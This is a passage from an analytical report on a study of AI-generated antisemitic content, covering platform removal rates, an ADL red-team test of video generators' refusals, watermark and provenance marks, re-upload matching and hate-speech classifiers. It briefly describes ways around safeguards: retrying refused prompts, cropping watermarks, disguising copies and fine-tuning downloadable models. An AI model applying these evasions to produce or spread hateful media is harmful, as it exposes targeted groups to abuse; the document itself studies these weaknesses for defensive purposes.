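Other groups have found much lower removal rates. The World Jewish Congress, which represents Jewish communities around the world, published an EU-wide study in August 2026. According to Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026), 81% of the antisemitic content stayed online. Formally flagging a post made almost no difference, as platforms removed about 19% of flagged posts and about 18% of unflagged ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*.

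The American campaign group StopAntisemitism did its own count in the same month, covering 49 accounts and 324 posts. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026) reports that TikTok banned 49% of the flagged accounts and acted on 48% of the posts. As in CyberWell's data, TikTok did better than Instagram and X, but its rate was far below 88%.

These studies used different posts, and probably different standards for calling a post antisemitic, so the gap does not prove that any of them is wrong. One likely reason for the gap is how the posts were reported. CyberWell can use priority channels for trusted flaggers at three of the four companies, while an ordinary user can usually only pick a category from a menu.

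CyberWell also repeatedly criticises the platforms for acting too late, but it doesn't say how long any post took to be removed. It infers the delay from view counts. Its press release says that AI-generated material "frequently remains online long enough" to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of views. The 102 violent posts had a calculated total of about 10.2 million views, so at most ten can have reached a million. A popular video can collect a large audience within hours, so a high view count may reflect fast spread as much as slow moderation.

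Measuring the delay would take three dates for each post: when it went up, when CyberWell reported it and when it disappeared. These would show how long the platform failed to notice the post and how long it took to act after the report. A platform could be slow at one and quick at the other. CyberWell must have at least the dates of its own reports, and its earlier work included tracking how long posts stayed up. CyberWell also doesn't say when it made its final check. If it checked all the posts on the same day, the platforms had many months to deal with those from June 2025 and perhaps only weeks for those from February 2026.

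### Did platforms remove AI posts more often than others?

CyberWell compares the 63.5% removal rate in its AI study with an average of 52.53% for all the antisemitic posts it recorded in 2025. It warns readers to treat the difference of eleven percentage points with caution and names two likely causes other than better moderation of AI-generated posts. The AI dataset contains more violent posts and far fewer posts from X, which supplied 8.1% of it but 37% of the annual dataset.

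Platforms removed AI posts at a higher rate than antisemitic posts in general almost entirely because of where CyberWell found the AI posts. If X had supplied 37% of them, with the other platforms in their existing proportions, the overall removal rate would have been about 49.8%, slightly below the 2025 average. If every platform had removed AI posts at its own 2025 rate for all antisemitic posts, the overall rate for this dataset would have been about 62%. The actual rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about five posts.

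The two averages may have been calculated differently. The PDF of the annual report gives 52.53%, but the web version gives 52.4%, which CyberWell could have obtained by averaging the four platforms' rates (52.44%). If so, each platform counted equally, no matter how many posts it supplied. The 63.5% instead gives each post equal weight. Averaging the platforms' rates for the AI dataset gives 50.8%.

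CyberWell's other explanation, the violent posts, would also account for the AI dataset's removal rate. Violent posts made up less than 16.6% of the annual dataset. If they had made up that share of the AI dataset, its removal rate would have been about 58%. This correction overlaps with the one for X, so the two can't be added together, but with either one there is little reason to think that platforms have become especially good at removing AI-generated antisemitism.

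In footnotes to the annual report, CyberWell gives separate removal rates for posts that broke a platform's rules and that it passed on to the platform. In 2025, TikTok removed 92.6% of these, Meta 76.6%, YouTube 36.8% and X 32.5%. All four removed a smaller share of the AI posts. If CyberWell reported the AI posts as violations, as its press release suggests, this would be the fairer comparison, and it would show every platform handling AI material worse than antisemitism in general. But the number of AI posts that broke the rules is missing, and if many broke none, the comparison would be unfair to the platforms.

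### Do explicit AI rules lead to more removals?

CyberWell argues that more explicit policies on AI-generated content probably explain why TikTok and Meta removed more posts. The two platforms with explicit statements do rank first, but they may simply be stricter about antisemitism in general. Comparing each platform with its own record for all antisemitic posts in 2025 removes most of this difference. The last two columns are calculations.

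| Platform | All antisemitic posts, 2025 | AI posts | AI posts removed, at the 2025 rate | AI posts actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 88.8% | 88.2% | 98 | 97 |
| Meta | 57.3% | 67% | 66 | 77 |
| YouTube | 34.2% | 28.1% | 19 | 16 |
| X | 29.5% | 20% | 7 | 5 |

TikTok is the most important case, because CyberWell regards its AI policy as the model for the others. TikTok removed AI posts at almost the same rate as antisemitic posts in general. The press release's claim that both TikTok and Meta "recorded significantly higher removal rates than their average" is therefore wrong about TikTok.

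Meta did remove AI posts more often, by nearly ten percentage points. One plausible reason is that Meta hosted the most violent posts, and platforms removed most posts of that kind. The decisions about the song and the account with 17 posts could also explain much of the difference of eleven posts. Meta's AI rule is a less convincing explanation, because Meta promises only to treat AI-generated violations like any others, which would mean removing AI posts at its usual rate.

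The data are compatible with explicit rules having a modest benefit or none. A weaker version of CyberWell's argument could still be true, that AI posts are harder to moderate and explicit rules keep removal rates from dropping. YouTube and X lack equally explicit rules, and both removed AI posts less often than their 2025 rates would predict. But the shortfall was three posts on YouTube and two on X, which could easily be due to chance.

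Changes over time also suggest that other things matter more than rules about AI. TikTok (2024) already required labels on realistic AI content in its April 2024 guidelines. It removed 65.1% of the antisemitic posts in CyberWell's data in 2024 and 88.8% in 2025. Over the same period, X's removal rate fell from 54.2% to 29.5%, which CyberWell links to X's growing preference for limiting the visibility of posts. A rule about AI is unlikely to have caused either change, since most of the posts probably had nothing to do with AI.

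YouTube's removal rate rose from 17.5% in 2024 to 34.2% in 2025, though CyberWell doubts that YouTube's moderation standards changed. In the last quarter of 2025, CyberWell joined YouTube's programme for priority flaggers and reported all the posts it had found that year through the new channel, which it writes probably explains the increase. For Holocaust denial and distortion, the rate rose from 30.8% to 58.3%. Better reporting seems to have led YouTube to remove more of the content that its written rules already banned.

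The ranking in the AI study may also reflect CyberWell's relationships with the platforms, since it had worked with TikTok and Meta for longer than with YouTube. TikTok and Meta are also the two with explicit AI rules, so four removal rates are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of a close relationship with CyberWell.

CyberWell has better evidence for a related claim, that platforms remove more when their rules name a specific kind of antisemitism. In 2025, platforms removed 59% of posts claiming that Jews secretly rule the world, a claim all the major platforms forbid. They removed about 50% of posts blaming Jews for disasters and other events, and 37% of posts accusing Jews of staging attacks on themselves. Most platforms have no rule about either of these accusations. CyberWell adds that platforms usually removed posts blaming Jews for events only when the posts also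 contained an older stereotype that the rules covered.

This pattern fits the idea that explicit rules help, but it isn't conclusive. A claim about world domination is also easier to recognise than a sly suggestion that a victim was acting, and the three kinds of post may have come from different platforms. A stronger test would follow one platform before and after it added such a rule. Still, the evidence is about rules that describe hateful ideas, so it gives platforms a reason to state in their rules that the "six million pizzas" joke mocks the Holocaust, whether a person or an AI model made the video. It gives them much less reason to expect results from a general clause about AI.

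### Limiting reach instead of removing posts

Neither CyberWell's report nor the detailed account of it in the trade publication PPC Land (2026) includes a response from any of the platforms. But X's general position is well known and is relevant to interpreting a removal rate of 20%.

In 2023 X adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". It argued that platforms should have more options than leaving a post up or taking it down, and that people should be able to express opinions without fear of censorship. When a post breaks its rules on hateful conduct, X can leave it on the user's page but make it harder for others to find. If X misjudges a post, this does less damage than removing it, which matters for the kinds of post about Israel whose status is disputed. It also lets researchers and journalists continue to examine the posts.

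CyberWell objects that X often limits posts only after they have spread widely, and that the posts in CyberWell's annual dataset still drew almost 30 million views. The objection about timing is serious, because a restriction does little once most of the audience has seen a post. But the view total can't show how well restrictions work once they are in place, because it combines views from before and after X restricted posts and includes posts that X never restricted. To measure that, CyberWell would need to record a post's views on the day X restricts it and again some weeks later.

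A removal rate counts a post with restricted reach as if the platform had done nothing. X may have limited the reach of some of the 20 posts it left up, and TikTok may have stopped recommending some of its remaining 13. X's low rate may therefore overstate its inaction, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. A post with restricted reach can still harm the people in it. The comment mocking the rabbi killed at Bondi Beach remains an insult to his family even if few people can find it.

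Later work by CyberWell is also consistent with X rarely deleting posts. In June 2026, CyberWell published a study of posts using the Arabic phrase "son of a Jew" as an insult. JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur* gives the removal rate on X as 0%. As in the AI study, this figure doesn't show whether X restricted any of the posts.

### The claim that removal rates have doubled

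CyberWell claims that average removal rates for reported antisemitic posts have more than doubled since 2022, from about 20% to over 50%. The claim comes from Cohen Montemayor's November 2026 remarks to the General Assembly of the Jewish Federations of North America.

Platforms have very probably become better at responding to CyberWell's reports, at least at TikTok, Meta and YouTube. The size of the improvement depends on the calculation. CyberWell gives an average rate of approximately 50% for 2024 and 52.5% for 2025, which suggests that progress had almost stopped. But the simple average of the four platforms' rates rose nearly six points, from 46.6% to 52.4%. CyberWell may not have used the same method in both years, and it does not explain how it calculated the 20% for 2022. One of its figures for Meta must also be wrong, because the annual report says the rate rose 10.3 points, from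 49.5% to 57.31%, but the difference is 7.8.

The average also hides differences between platforms. Between 2024 and 2025, three of the four companies removed a larger share of the posts, while the share X removed fell to barely half of what it had been.

It is harder to establish how much of the improvement CyberWell caused. The strongest evidence comes from YouTube, and The Jerusalem Post quotes Cohen Montemayor as saying that YouTube's higher removal rate "demonstrates the impact of partnering with an organization like CyberWell". The timing supports this, since the rate rose when CyberWell gained access to the priority channel and reported a year's worth of posts through it. But this shows an effect only on the posts that CyberWell found. YouTube could remove all of those and still host thousands of videos that no specialist has seen. In the AI study, it removed only 16 of the 57 videos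 that CyberWell had collected.

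## How well do AI generators refuse antisemitic requests?

A platform can act on a video only after someone posts it, but the company behind the generator can refuse the request to make it. CyberWell argues that AI companies often fail to do this, though it did not test any generators itself. The posts it collected prove that some antisemitic material gets through, but they can't show how many requests the tools refuse, because a refused request produces nothing to post.

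### Four layers of safeguards

Developers can add the first safeguards during training by removing hateful material from the training data and then adjusting the model using people's ratings of its output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither step makes a model incapable of producing hateful images, because the ability to draw a concentration camp for a history lesson also lets it draw one for a joke.

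Models also absorb prejudices that no single training image expresses. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues found that Sora's videos associated white Americans with pleasantness more strongly than they did Black Americans, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. Instructions to avoid stereotypes shifted the videos towards marginalised groups across the board, which strengthened Sora's existing tendency to show janitors and postal workers as Black. The study did not cover Jews, but it shows that a generator can add stereotypes nobody requested and that simple instructions to avoid them can make some of them worse.

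In the second layer, software checks the prompt for words or patterns associated with forbidden content before the model generates anything. It can then refuse the request or steer the user towards a safer version.

A third check examines the output, because models fill in details that the request left open. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives an example in *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. One of its test requests referred to an online network that exploits children and is known by a number. The request did not ask for sound, but Sora 2 added a line of dialogue in which a cartoon child called the number lucky. The safeguards apparently treated this number as an ordinary one. A video with speech needs checks on the pictures, the sound and the two together, whereas much of the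 hatred in a song is in the lyrics, which software can check as text.

Finally, companies can act against accounts. In its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find behaviour that suggests misuse. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may revoke access when it detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence with its tools. That statement doesn't cover a user who keeps asking for Holocaust jokes without planning violence.

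Outsiders know little about how often any of these layers works. CyberWell rightly complains that AI companies' transparency reports mostly cover government requests and legal compliance. Readers would learn much more about hateful content from counts of refused requests and suspended accounts.

### Why a stereotype passes more easily than a slur

Software can catch most requests that contain a slur by checking them against a list, because slurs are known words with few innocent uses. Stereotypes are harder to catch because they usually combine elements that are harmless on their own. Someone who asks for a family in traditional Jewish dress with a pile of gold coins may want a caricature about greed, or may want a Hanukkah greeting, since children traditionally receive chocolate coins at the holiday. A filter that blocked every scene combining Jews and money would also block the greeting,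 along with a documentary about medieval moneylending.

To tell these requests apart, the software has to interpret the combination, which often requires knowledge held mainly by antisemites and people who study antisemitism. The joke about baking six million pizzas contains no insult or violence, so a reviewer who doesn't recognise six million as the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust will see only a silly question about baking.

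Sometimes content becomes hateful only after the generator has produced it. In the Facebook comment about Venezuela, for example, the user wrote the caption outside the generator, so no check on the picture could have caught it.

AI generators also failed to refuse some less subtle requests. The ADL found that three of the four tools it tested produced a mostly accurate video of the blood libel from a request that openly mentioned a Jewish man. It argues that basic testing with well-known antisemitic stereotypes should have caught this, and recommends that companies run such tests and hire people who follow extremist language.

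### The ADL's test

Between 11 August and 6 October 2025, ADL analysts gave the same 50 requests to four video generators. Some requests openly used phrases or symbols of known extremist groups, and others used coded language. The number of videos produced is calculated here from the number of refusals.

| Tool | Company | Refused | Produced a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 30 | 20 |
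| Veo 3 | Google | 10 | 40 |
| Character-3 | Hedra | 2 | 48 |
| Sora 1 | OpenAI | 0 | 50 |

In its press release, *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025), the ADL says that the tools produced such content "at least 40%" of the time. That is the rate for the strictest tool, while the four tools together complied with 158 of 200 requests, or 79%. The press release also implies that all four depicted the blood libel, but according to the full article, Sora 2 refused that request.

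The difference between Sora 2 and Veo 3 is too large to be due to chance, since both received the same requests. Hedra's tool and Sora 1 differ by only two refusals, which may be due to chance. The ADL doesn't report running each request more than once, although a generator can refuse a request one time and accept it another.

The ADL notes that the videos varied in how closely they followed the requests, and a tool that turned a hateful request into a harmless clip would still count as failing to refuse. The number of hateful videos is therefore at most 158. Some requests concerned mass shooters, white supremacist slogans or violent online communities rather than Jews, and the ADL gives no separate refusal rate for the antisemitic requests.

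The ADL wrote its requests to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users ask for such videos or get them. It also didn't include harmless requests for comparison. A generator that refused every request that mentioned Jews would have done very well, even though a synagogue couldn't have used it to announce a concert. With fifty harmless requests on similar subjects, the ADL could have measured how often each tool refuses legitimate requests.

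Sora 2's result may also make it look better at refusing antisemitic requests than it is. The ADL had shared requests with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused several of them. This suggests that sharing examples with a developer can help, but also that some of the 30 refusals may reflect preparation for those particular requests. The ADL tested Sora 2 in the first week after its release on 30 September, before OpenAI had much experience of how the public would use it.

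Users can try again after a refusal, so even a genuine refusal rate of 60% would stop fewer than 60% of determined users. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of refusal, someone who made three attempts would get at least one video 78% of the time. Action against accounts matters because it's the only safeguard that penalizes repeated attempts, but the ADL did not test it.

The ADL tested only some of the tools in CyberWell's report. It tested Sora and Veo, but not Suno, which produced the song about Tel Aviv, or Grok Imagine. CyberWell writes that TikTok users often used Sora to make their videos portraying Jews as greedy. It does not say which version they used, but even the strictest tool in the ADL's test let through 20 requests.

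### Do the companies' rules name protected groups?

CyberWell complains that AI companies ban hate in general terms without defining which groups they protect. It exempts Suno from this criticism because Suno's guidelines forbid promoting discrimination, hate or violence based on race, religion, gender, sexuality "or other protected characteristics".

The complaint is accurate for Google, whose *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" without listing any groups. The policy also bans attempts to manipulate a model into breaking the rules. Google explains in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it allows exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. CyberWell worries that these exceptions will make decisions inconsistent. They might, but without them a teacher could not use the tool to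 illustrate a lesson on Nazi propaganda.

OpenAI's rule has no list, but its narrow wording is a more serious weakness. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* (2025) forbids "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", as well as threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation. A cartoon of greedy Jews contains no violence and may not target any particular person, so OpenAI would have to interpret "harassment" broadly to cover it. The policy in force during the ADL's test was broader because, according to the ADL, it prohibited Sora users from promoting hate. OpenAI revised its rules again on 20 November 2026, but its summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists no change to the wording on hate.

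CyberWell does not examine the rules of xAI, the company behind Grok. The omission is surprising because CyberWell's report features a video made with Grok Imagine, and its press release lists Grok among the tools people used to mass-produce antisemitic content.

A clearer definition would help human reviewers decide whether to suspend an account and give users fairer warning, but it is much less certain to change what a generator refuses. OpenAI made both Sora 1 and Sora 2, and the ADL describes one set of OpenAI rules covering Sora users at the time, yet one version refused none of the requests and the other refused 30. Since the written rules were the same, the difference must come from how OpenAI built the two products. Hedra's rules forbid "discriminating against or harming individuals or groups", yet its tool refused only two requests.

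Suno, the company with the clearest definition, made the tool used to create the most widespread song in CyberWell's dataset. The song's lyrics address Jews by name. CyberWell does not say whether Suno's current guidelines were already in force in June 2025, and a single song can't show that definitions are useless. But Suno's safeguards did not stop the song, even though its lyrics were far easier for a filter to catch than a wordless cartoon.

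### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

Of CyberWell's two explanations, the evidence strongly favours the business decision given in its report over the misuse cited in its press release.

OpenAI did not mention hateful videos in either of two quoted explanations for shutting down Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quotes a statement in which the company mentioned its narrower focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the Sora team would continue research that could help robots. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company needed "to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

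Outside reporting also points to commercial reasons for closing Sora, although a company might prefer to talk about focus rather than admit that it had lost control of a product. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of computing power, competition from Anthropic and Google, and a 45% fall in downloads of the app by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which put the cost at about a million dollars a day and found that the number of users had halved from a peak of about one million. Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, which summarises the same investigation, attributes the decision to OpenAI wanting the computing power for its coding and business products, rather than to the bills or the copyright problems.

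According to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI restricted Sora videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. The Journal also reported worries inside the company that low-quality videos would damage its brand. These problems may have made Sora easier to give up, but they concerned deepfakes, copyright and quality, and none of this reporting mentions antisemitism as a reason for shutting it down.

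One source, the OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App After Deepfake Harms and Backlash* (2026), supports CyberWell's press release. This entry in a database of AI incidents says that misuse prompted the closure. However, the OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI's statement and the Journal's reporting.

OpenAI's reported actions since then also fit a commercial explanation. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarises the plan in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). OpenAI was negotiating to let a start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora project, adapt Sora into a tool for professional filmmakers in return for shares. The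 plan suggests that OpenAI still considers the model worth selling, but it does not rule out concern about misuse as a reason for the closure, because film professionals are a different market from the general public.

### Which tools remain?

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. The closure did not affect videos people had already downloaded.

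Sora's closure probably did little to reduce the supply of antisemitic videos. The Information notes that Google and xAI continued to develop video generation, and in the ADL's test Google's Veo 3 refused only a third as many requests as Sora 2. Unless Google has strengthened its safeguards since then, people who switched from Sora to Veo moved to a more permissive tool. OpenAI still offers image generation, and on 4 November 2026 it announced a new version, Images 2.6, which can also make GIFs, a common format for memes.

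Users can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see requests, check results or suspend accounts. The developer can supply filters with the model, but users can usually leave them out. The safeguards built in during training remain, but CyberWell notes that further training, known as fine-tuning, can weaken them. It adds that companies often place their checks around a model rather than inside it, so some may also be missing when outside software connects to the model through an API.

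CyberWell cites a December 2025 ADL study whose title says that downloadable models "fall short on guardrails" against antisemitic and dangerous content. CyberWell does not report how many of the 307 posts came from such models. Its method would probably miss many posts made with them, because a video made on a private computer might not carry a company's watermark.

Stricter refusals are still useful, although downloadable models limit what they can achieve. Running a good video model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical skill, while a hosted generator needs only a one-sentence prompt and a few seconds. If Veo or Grok refused a request, a committed propagandist might switch to a downloadable model, but many people who post a hateful joke on impulse probably wouldn't.

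## Can platforms detect and label such content automatically?

Platforms receive far more uploads than people could check, so once a generator has produced a hateful video, software is usually the next safeguard. It has to recognise both that the video is AI-generated and that its message is antisemitic.

Recognising that a video is AI-generated, as TikTok correctly did with the bank-robbing squirrel, does little to help a platform detect hate. Most AI-generated videos are harmless, so a platform that recognised every one of them would still have to find the few hateful ones. It would also miss all the antisemitic posts made without AI.

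The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* shows that whether a video is AI-made is a separate question from whether it is hate speech. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Facebook deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. That reason would apply equally to a genuine recording.

### Three kinds of mark

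A visible watermark, such as Sora's, is part of the image, so it survives downloading, compression and screen recording, and anyone can read it. But a user can crop it, blur it or cover it with a sticker, and an AI editing tool can fill in the area behind it. People can also add a false watermark to real footage. After an attack like the one at Bondi Beach, that would let them dismiss real pictures of the victims as AI-generated.

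Some AI generators add a hidden watermark, a slight pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Google uses one called SynthID in Veo. The pattern runs through the whole file, so it often survives compression or having a corner cropped out. Heavy editing, filming the video off a screen, or running it through a second AI model can destroy the pattern. A platform also needs the right detector, because one built for Google's watermark won't recognise another company's.

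The third kind is signed metadata, information attached to a file that viewers don't see. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A generator that follows the standard writes a record of which tool made the file. It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a key that only the generator's developer holds. A platform can check the signature with a matching public key and calculate the hash again. If anyone has altered the video or the record, the check fails.

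Although C2PA data is hard to forge, it is easily lost. A screenshot or screen recording is a new file without the record, and an app may discard metadata when it compresses an upload. A valid record is good evidence that AI made a video, but a missing record doesn't show whether AI was used.

All three marks also depend on the generator's developer, so videos from downloadable models may carry none. Software can look for statistical traces of AI in an unmarked file, as the detector in the 4chan study did, but those traces change with every new generator and fade with compression. CyberWell cites the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for the finding that labels, watermarks and detection software work inconsistently.

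### From detection to a label

Even when a platform suspects that content is AI-generated, it may decide not to label it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) describes an apparently AI-made video that hundreds of Facebook users reported. Meta decided that the video did not break its misinformation policy and did not need an AI label. The Board took up the case in April 2026.

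A count of missing labels would include both posts that software failed to recognise as AI-generated and posts that the rules didn't require to be labelled. CyberWell's analysts checked for labels, so its dataset could have given a rough idea of how often they appear on antisemitic AI posts, but CyberWell doesn't publish the number. It would probably be too high, because a label made a post easier to include in the dataset.

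The Board has since criticised Meta's approach more broadly and asked the company to prioritise user reports of AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). That would be a sensible use of imperfect detection, because a wrong guess about AI would change a post's place in the queue and a moderator would still judge the message.

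### Tracing re-uploads

Marks can also help a platform find more material from a source it already knows. CyberWell found one Sora handle on at least three TikTok accounts. It suggests that platforms use marks like this to look for shared copies once they have decided that the original breaks their rules.

A platform's software could read the creator's handle from a removed video, search other uploads for it and send the matches to a moderator. Deleting the matches automatically would be riskier, because the creator may also have made harmless videos and anyone can paste a stranger's handle onto a hateful one. The platform could also give the handle to the AI company, which could suspend the account. OpenAI can no longer suspend Sora users this way because it has closed the tool, but the old videos still carry the handles.

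CyberWell presents the three accounts as evidence that videos keep circulating after a platform acts against individual accounts. The two videos it describes are weak evidence for this because they are different works with the same mark, rather than copies of one video. One mocks the gas chambers and plays down the number of victims, and the other is a fake film trailer about supposed Jewish control of politics. CyberWell also gives no dates for any removal or later upload, and doesn't say whether one person ran all three accounts. The example does show that a handle can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated.

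A platform doesn't need a watermark to find copies of a removed video, because it can store a fingerprint of the video and compare new uploads with it. An ordinary hash, like the one in C2PA, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash allows for small differences. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to a small grid and records which squares are lighter than their neighbours as a string of ones and zeros. A compressed copy's string differs from the original's in only a few places, and the platform decides how many differences to accept. For video, the software repeats this with frames from different moments. For audio, it can store the pattern of the strongest frequencies, which lets it recognise a song even when someone is talking over it.

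Matching works well for the song about Tel Aviv because the recording stays the same whatever pictures people add. It works poorly for the "promised 3,000 years ago" videos because each new object means a new video with new pixels and sound, and even the same prompt entered twice usually gives two different files. Users can also disguise a copy by mirroring it, adding a border or changing its speed. If a platform allows for more differences between files, it will catch more of these copies but also match more unrelated videos.

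Matching can also multiply mistakes. The software compares files without accounting for why someone posted them, so a lecture about antisemitism that includes a clip from a hateful video may match that video. If a moderator wrongly removes one satirical video, the system can then remove every copy.

### How much do automated systems disagree?

Matching finds only content that someone has already judged. To recognise new posts, platforms use classifiers (software that sorts content into categories) and, increasingly, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

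*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including four general language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three purpose-built moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The researchers used templates to build more than 1.3 million English sentences about 125 groups. Most combined "all" or "some" members of a group with a hateful phrase, often followed by a call to act against them, and the rest were positive or neutral. Because the same phrases were used for each group, the researchers could see whether a system treated the groups differently.

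Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 with Google's Perspective tool to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation tool. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.970 with Mistral's tool but only 0.588 with GPT-4o. Different scores don't necessarily lead to different decisions, because the tools use different thresholds. Mistral's flagged sentences above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. But Fasching and Lelkes also found inconsistencies in the yes-or-no decisions, and the general models needed a higher score to flag hatred of some groups than of others.

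A platform would probably see less disagreement than this. The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what they would do by default, but a platform can supply its own rules. Much more capable models have also replaced the ones in the test. The result is still a good reason to test a system on each group separately, since a system can score well overall and still protect one group poorly.

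CyberWell cites this study as evidence that AI moderation has difficulty with hatred expressed through indirect narratives instead of slurs, but the researchers did not test that. Their "implicit" sentences were compliments that contained a slur, for example one calling all members of a group great people but using an insulting name for them. Sentences of this kind with antisemitic slurs averaged 0.526, which shows uncertainty, but the software still had a slur to detect. Fasching and Lelkes warn that their templates cannot reproduce coded language or subtle cultural references, which the squirrel and the six million pizzas depend on.

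### Coded antisemitism

Better evidence on that point comes from Becker, Blatter and Stanevich (2026), in *Decoding antisemitism online*. Blatter works for Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, and the project behind the article applies the IHRA definition. In its pilot phase, researchers classified more than 100,000 comments in English, German and French from mainstream media platforms. They distinguished four kinds of comment:

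- explicit hostility, such as a call for violence against Jews
- comments that become antisemitic only through the rest of the thread, such as "They control the world" below a comment about Jews
- comments that require cultural knowledge, such as a suggestion that a Jewish financier needs a "shower", which alludes to the gas chambers
- grey-zone comments that also have a plausible innocent reading, which the researchers do not count as antisemitic

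The researchers used these comments to train versions of BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for classification. The models were highly accurate on explicit antisemitism, moderately accurate on implicit forms, and poor in the grey zone. They did best where the human coders agreed. More training examples alone would not fix the weaker results, because the models learn from the coders' decisions and cannot resolve their disagreements.

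Antisemitic language also changes with events. Becker and colleagues compared YouTube comments on the Hamas attack of October 2023 with comments on the murder of two Israeli embassy employees in Washington in May 2025. Approval or justification of violence was the most common type of antisemitic comment in the first set but the third most common in the second, where conspiracy theories ranked first. Software trained on the earlier comments would have learned to detect open celebration just as denial and irony were becoming more important.

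Emojis make automatic detection harder. After the October attack, some users posted paraglider emojis to refer to how some of the attackers had entered Israel. A list of forbidden words would not catch these posts, and banning the emoji would also block harmless ones, such as posts about holidays.

### What a score of 0.69 means

Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) in which another version of BERT achieved an F1 score of about 0.69 for antisemitic texts and 0.96 for other texts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are antisemitic, with recall, the share of antisemitic texts that the software flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a high score requires both to be high.

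If precision and recall were equal, the software would miss 31 of every 100 antisemitic texts, and 31 of every 100 flags would be wrong. The score of 0.96 would mean that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the texts that were not antisemitic. By calculation, about 11% of the test texts would have to be antisemitic for these numbers to be consistent.

The share of antisemitic posts is much lower on a large platform. If it were one in 1,000, a million posts would include 1,000 antisemitic ones. The same software would find 690 of them and wrongly flag almost 40,000 other posts, about 58 for every correct flag. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but the problem affects any search for something rare.

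A platform can reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher score before it flags a post, but more antisemitic posts will then get through. It can also have people check the flags, as CyberWell does, though that takes time.

A platform can instead give a language model the written rule, let it answer "ambiguous", and ask for its reasons. Becker and colleagues see several advantages, including easier adaptation to new comments and some ability to work across languages. They also cite an evaluation by Patel and colleagues (2025), which found that language models, too, have the most trouble with implicit antisemitism and with borderline cases between political criticism and prejudice.

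*xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist to make automated decisions easier to understand. For the bank-robbery video, such a checklist might include questions about whether the costume marks the squirrel as Jewish, whether the squirrel commits a crime, and whether that crime repeats a known stereotype. If the software misclassified the video, a reviewer could see which answer caused the error.

These results all come from written text, while most of CyberWell's dataset is videos, images and songs. To judge a video, software has to transcribe the speech, read any words on the screen, identify what the pictures show and work out what they all mean together. One Instagram video in CyberWell's later research shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the number six million and a juice box emoji. Software should recognise Hitler and the camp fairly easily, but a documentary might show both,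 so the software also has to detect that the dancing is a celebration and that the emoji refers to Jews.

AI may also make hateful text harder to detect. *HateBench* (2025) reports that existing detectors had difficulty classifying hate speech written by newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. If people also use AI to write their captions and lyrics, filters trained on ordinary insults may miss more of the hateful ones.

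### Wrongful removals

Software can leave up an antisemitic post or remove a legitimate one, and reducing one error often increases the other. According to Becker and colleagues, a study by Steffen and colleagues (2024) found both errors in Google's Perspective. Three-quarters of the antisemitic comments scored below the threshold for toxic language. The tool also often misclassified comments objecting to antisemitism because it reacted to words such as "Jew" and "Israel".

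A simple filter may treat posts that oppose antisemitism the same as antisemitic ones, which harms the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who explains why the "six million pizzas" joke is false has to mention the pizzas, the victims and probably the gas chambers. A history teacher's video may show swastikas and quote Nazi propaganda. These posts share most of their words and pictures with the material they oppose.

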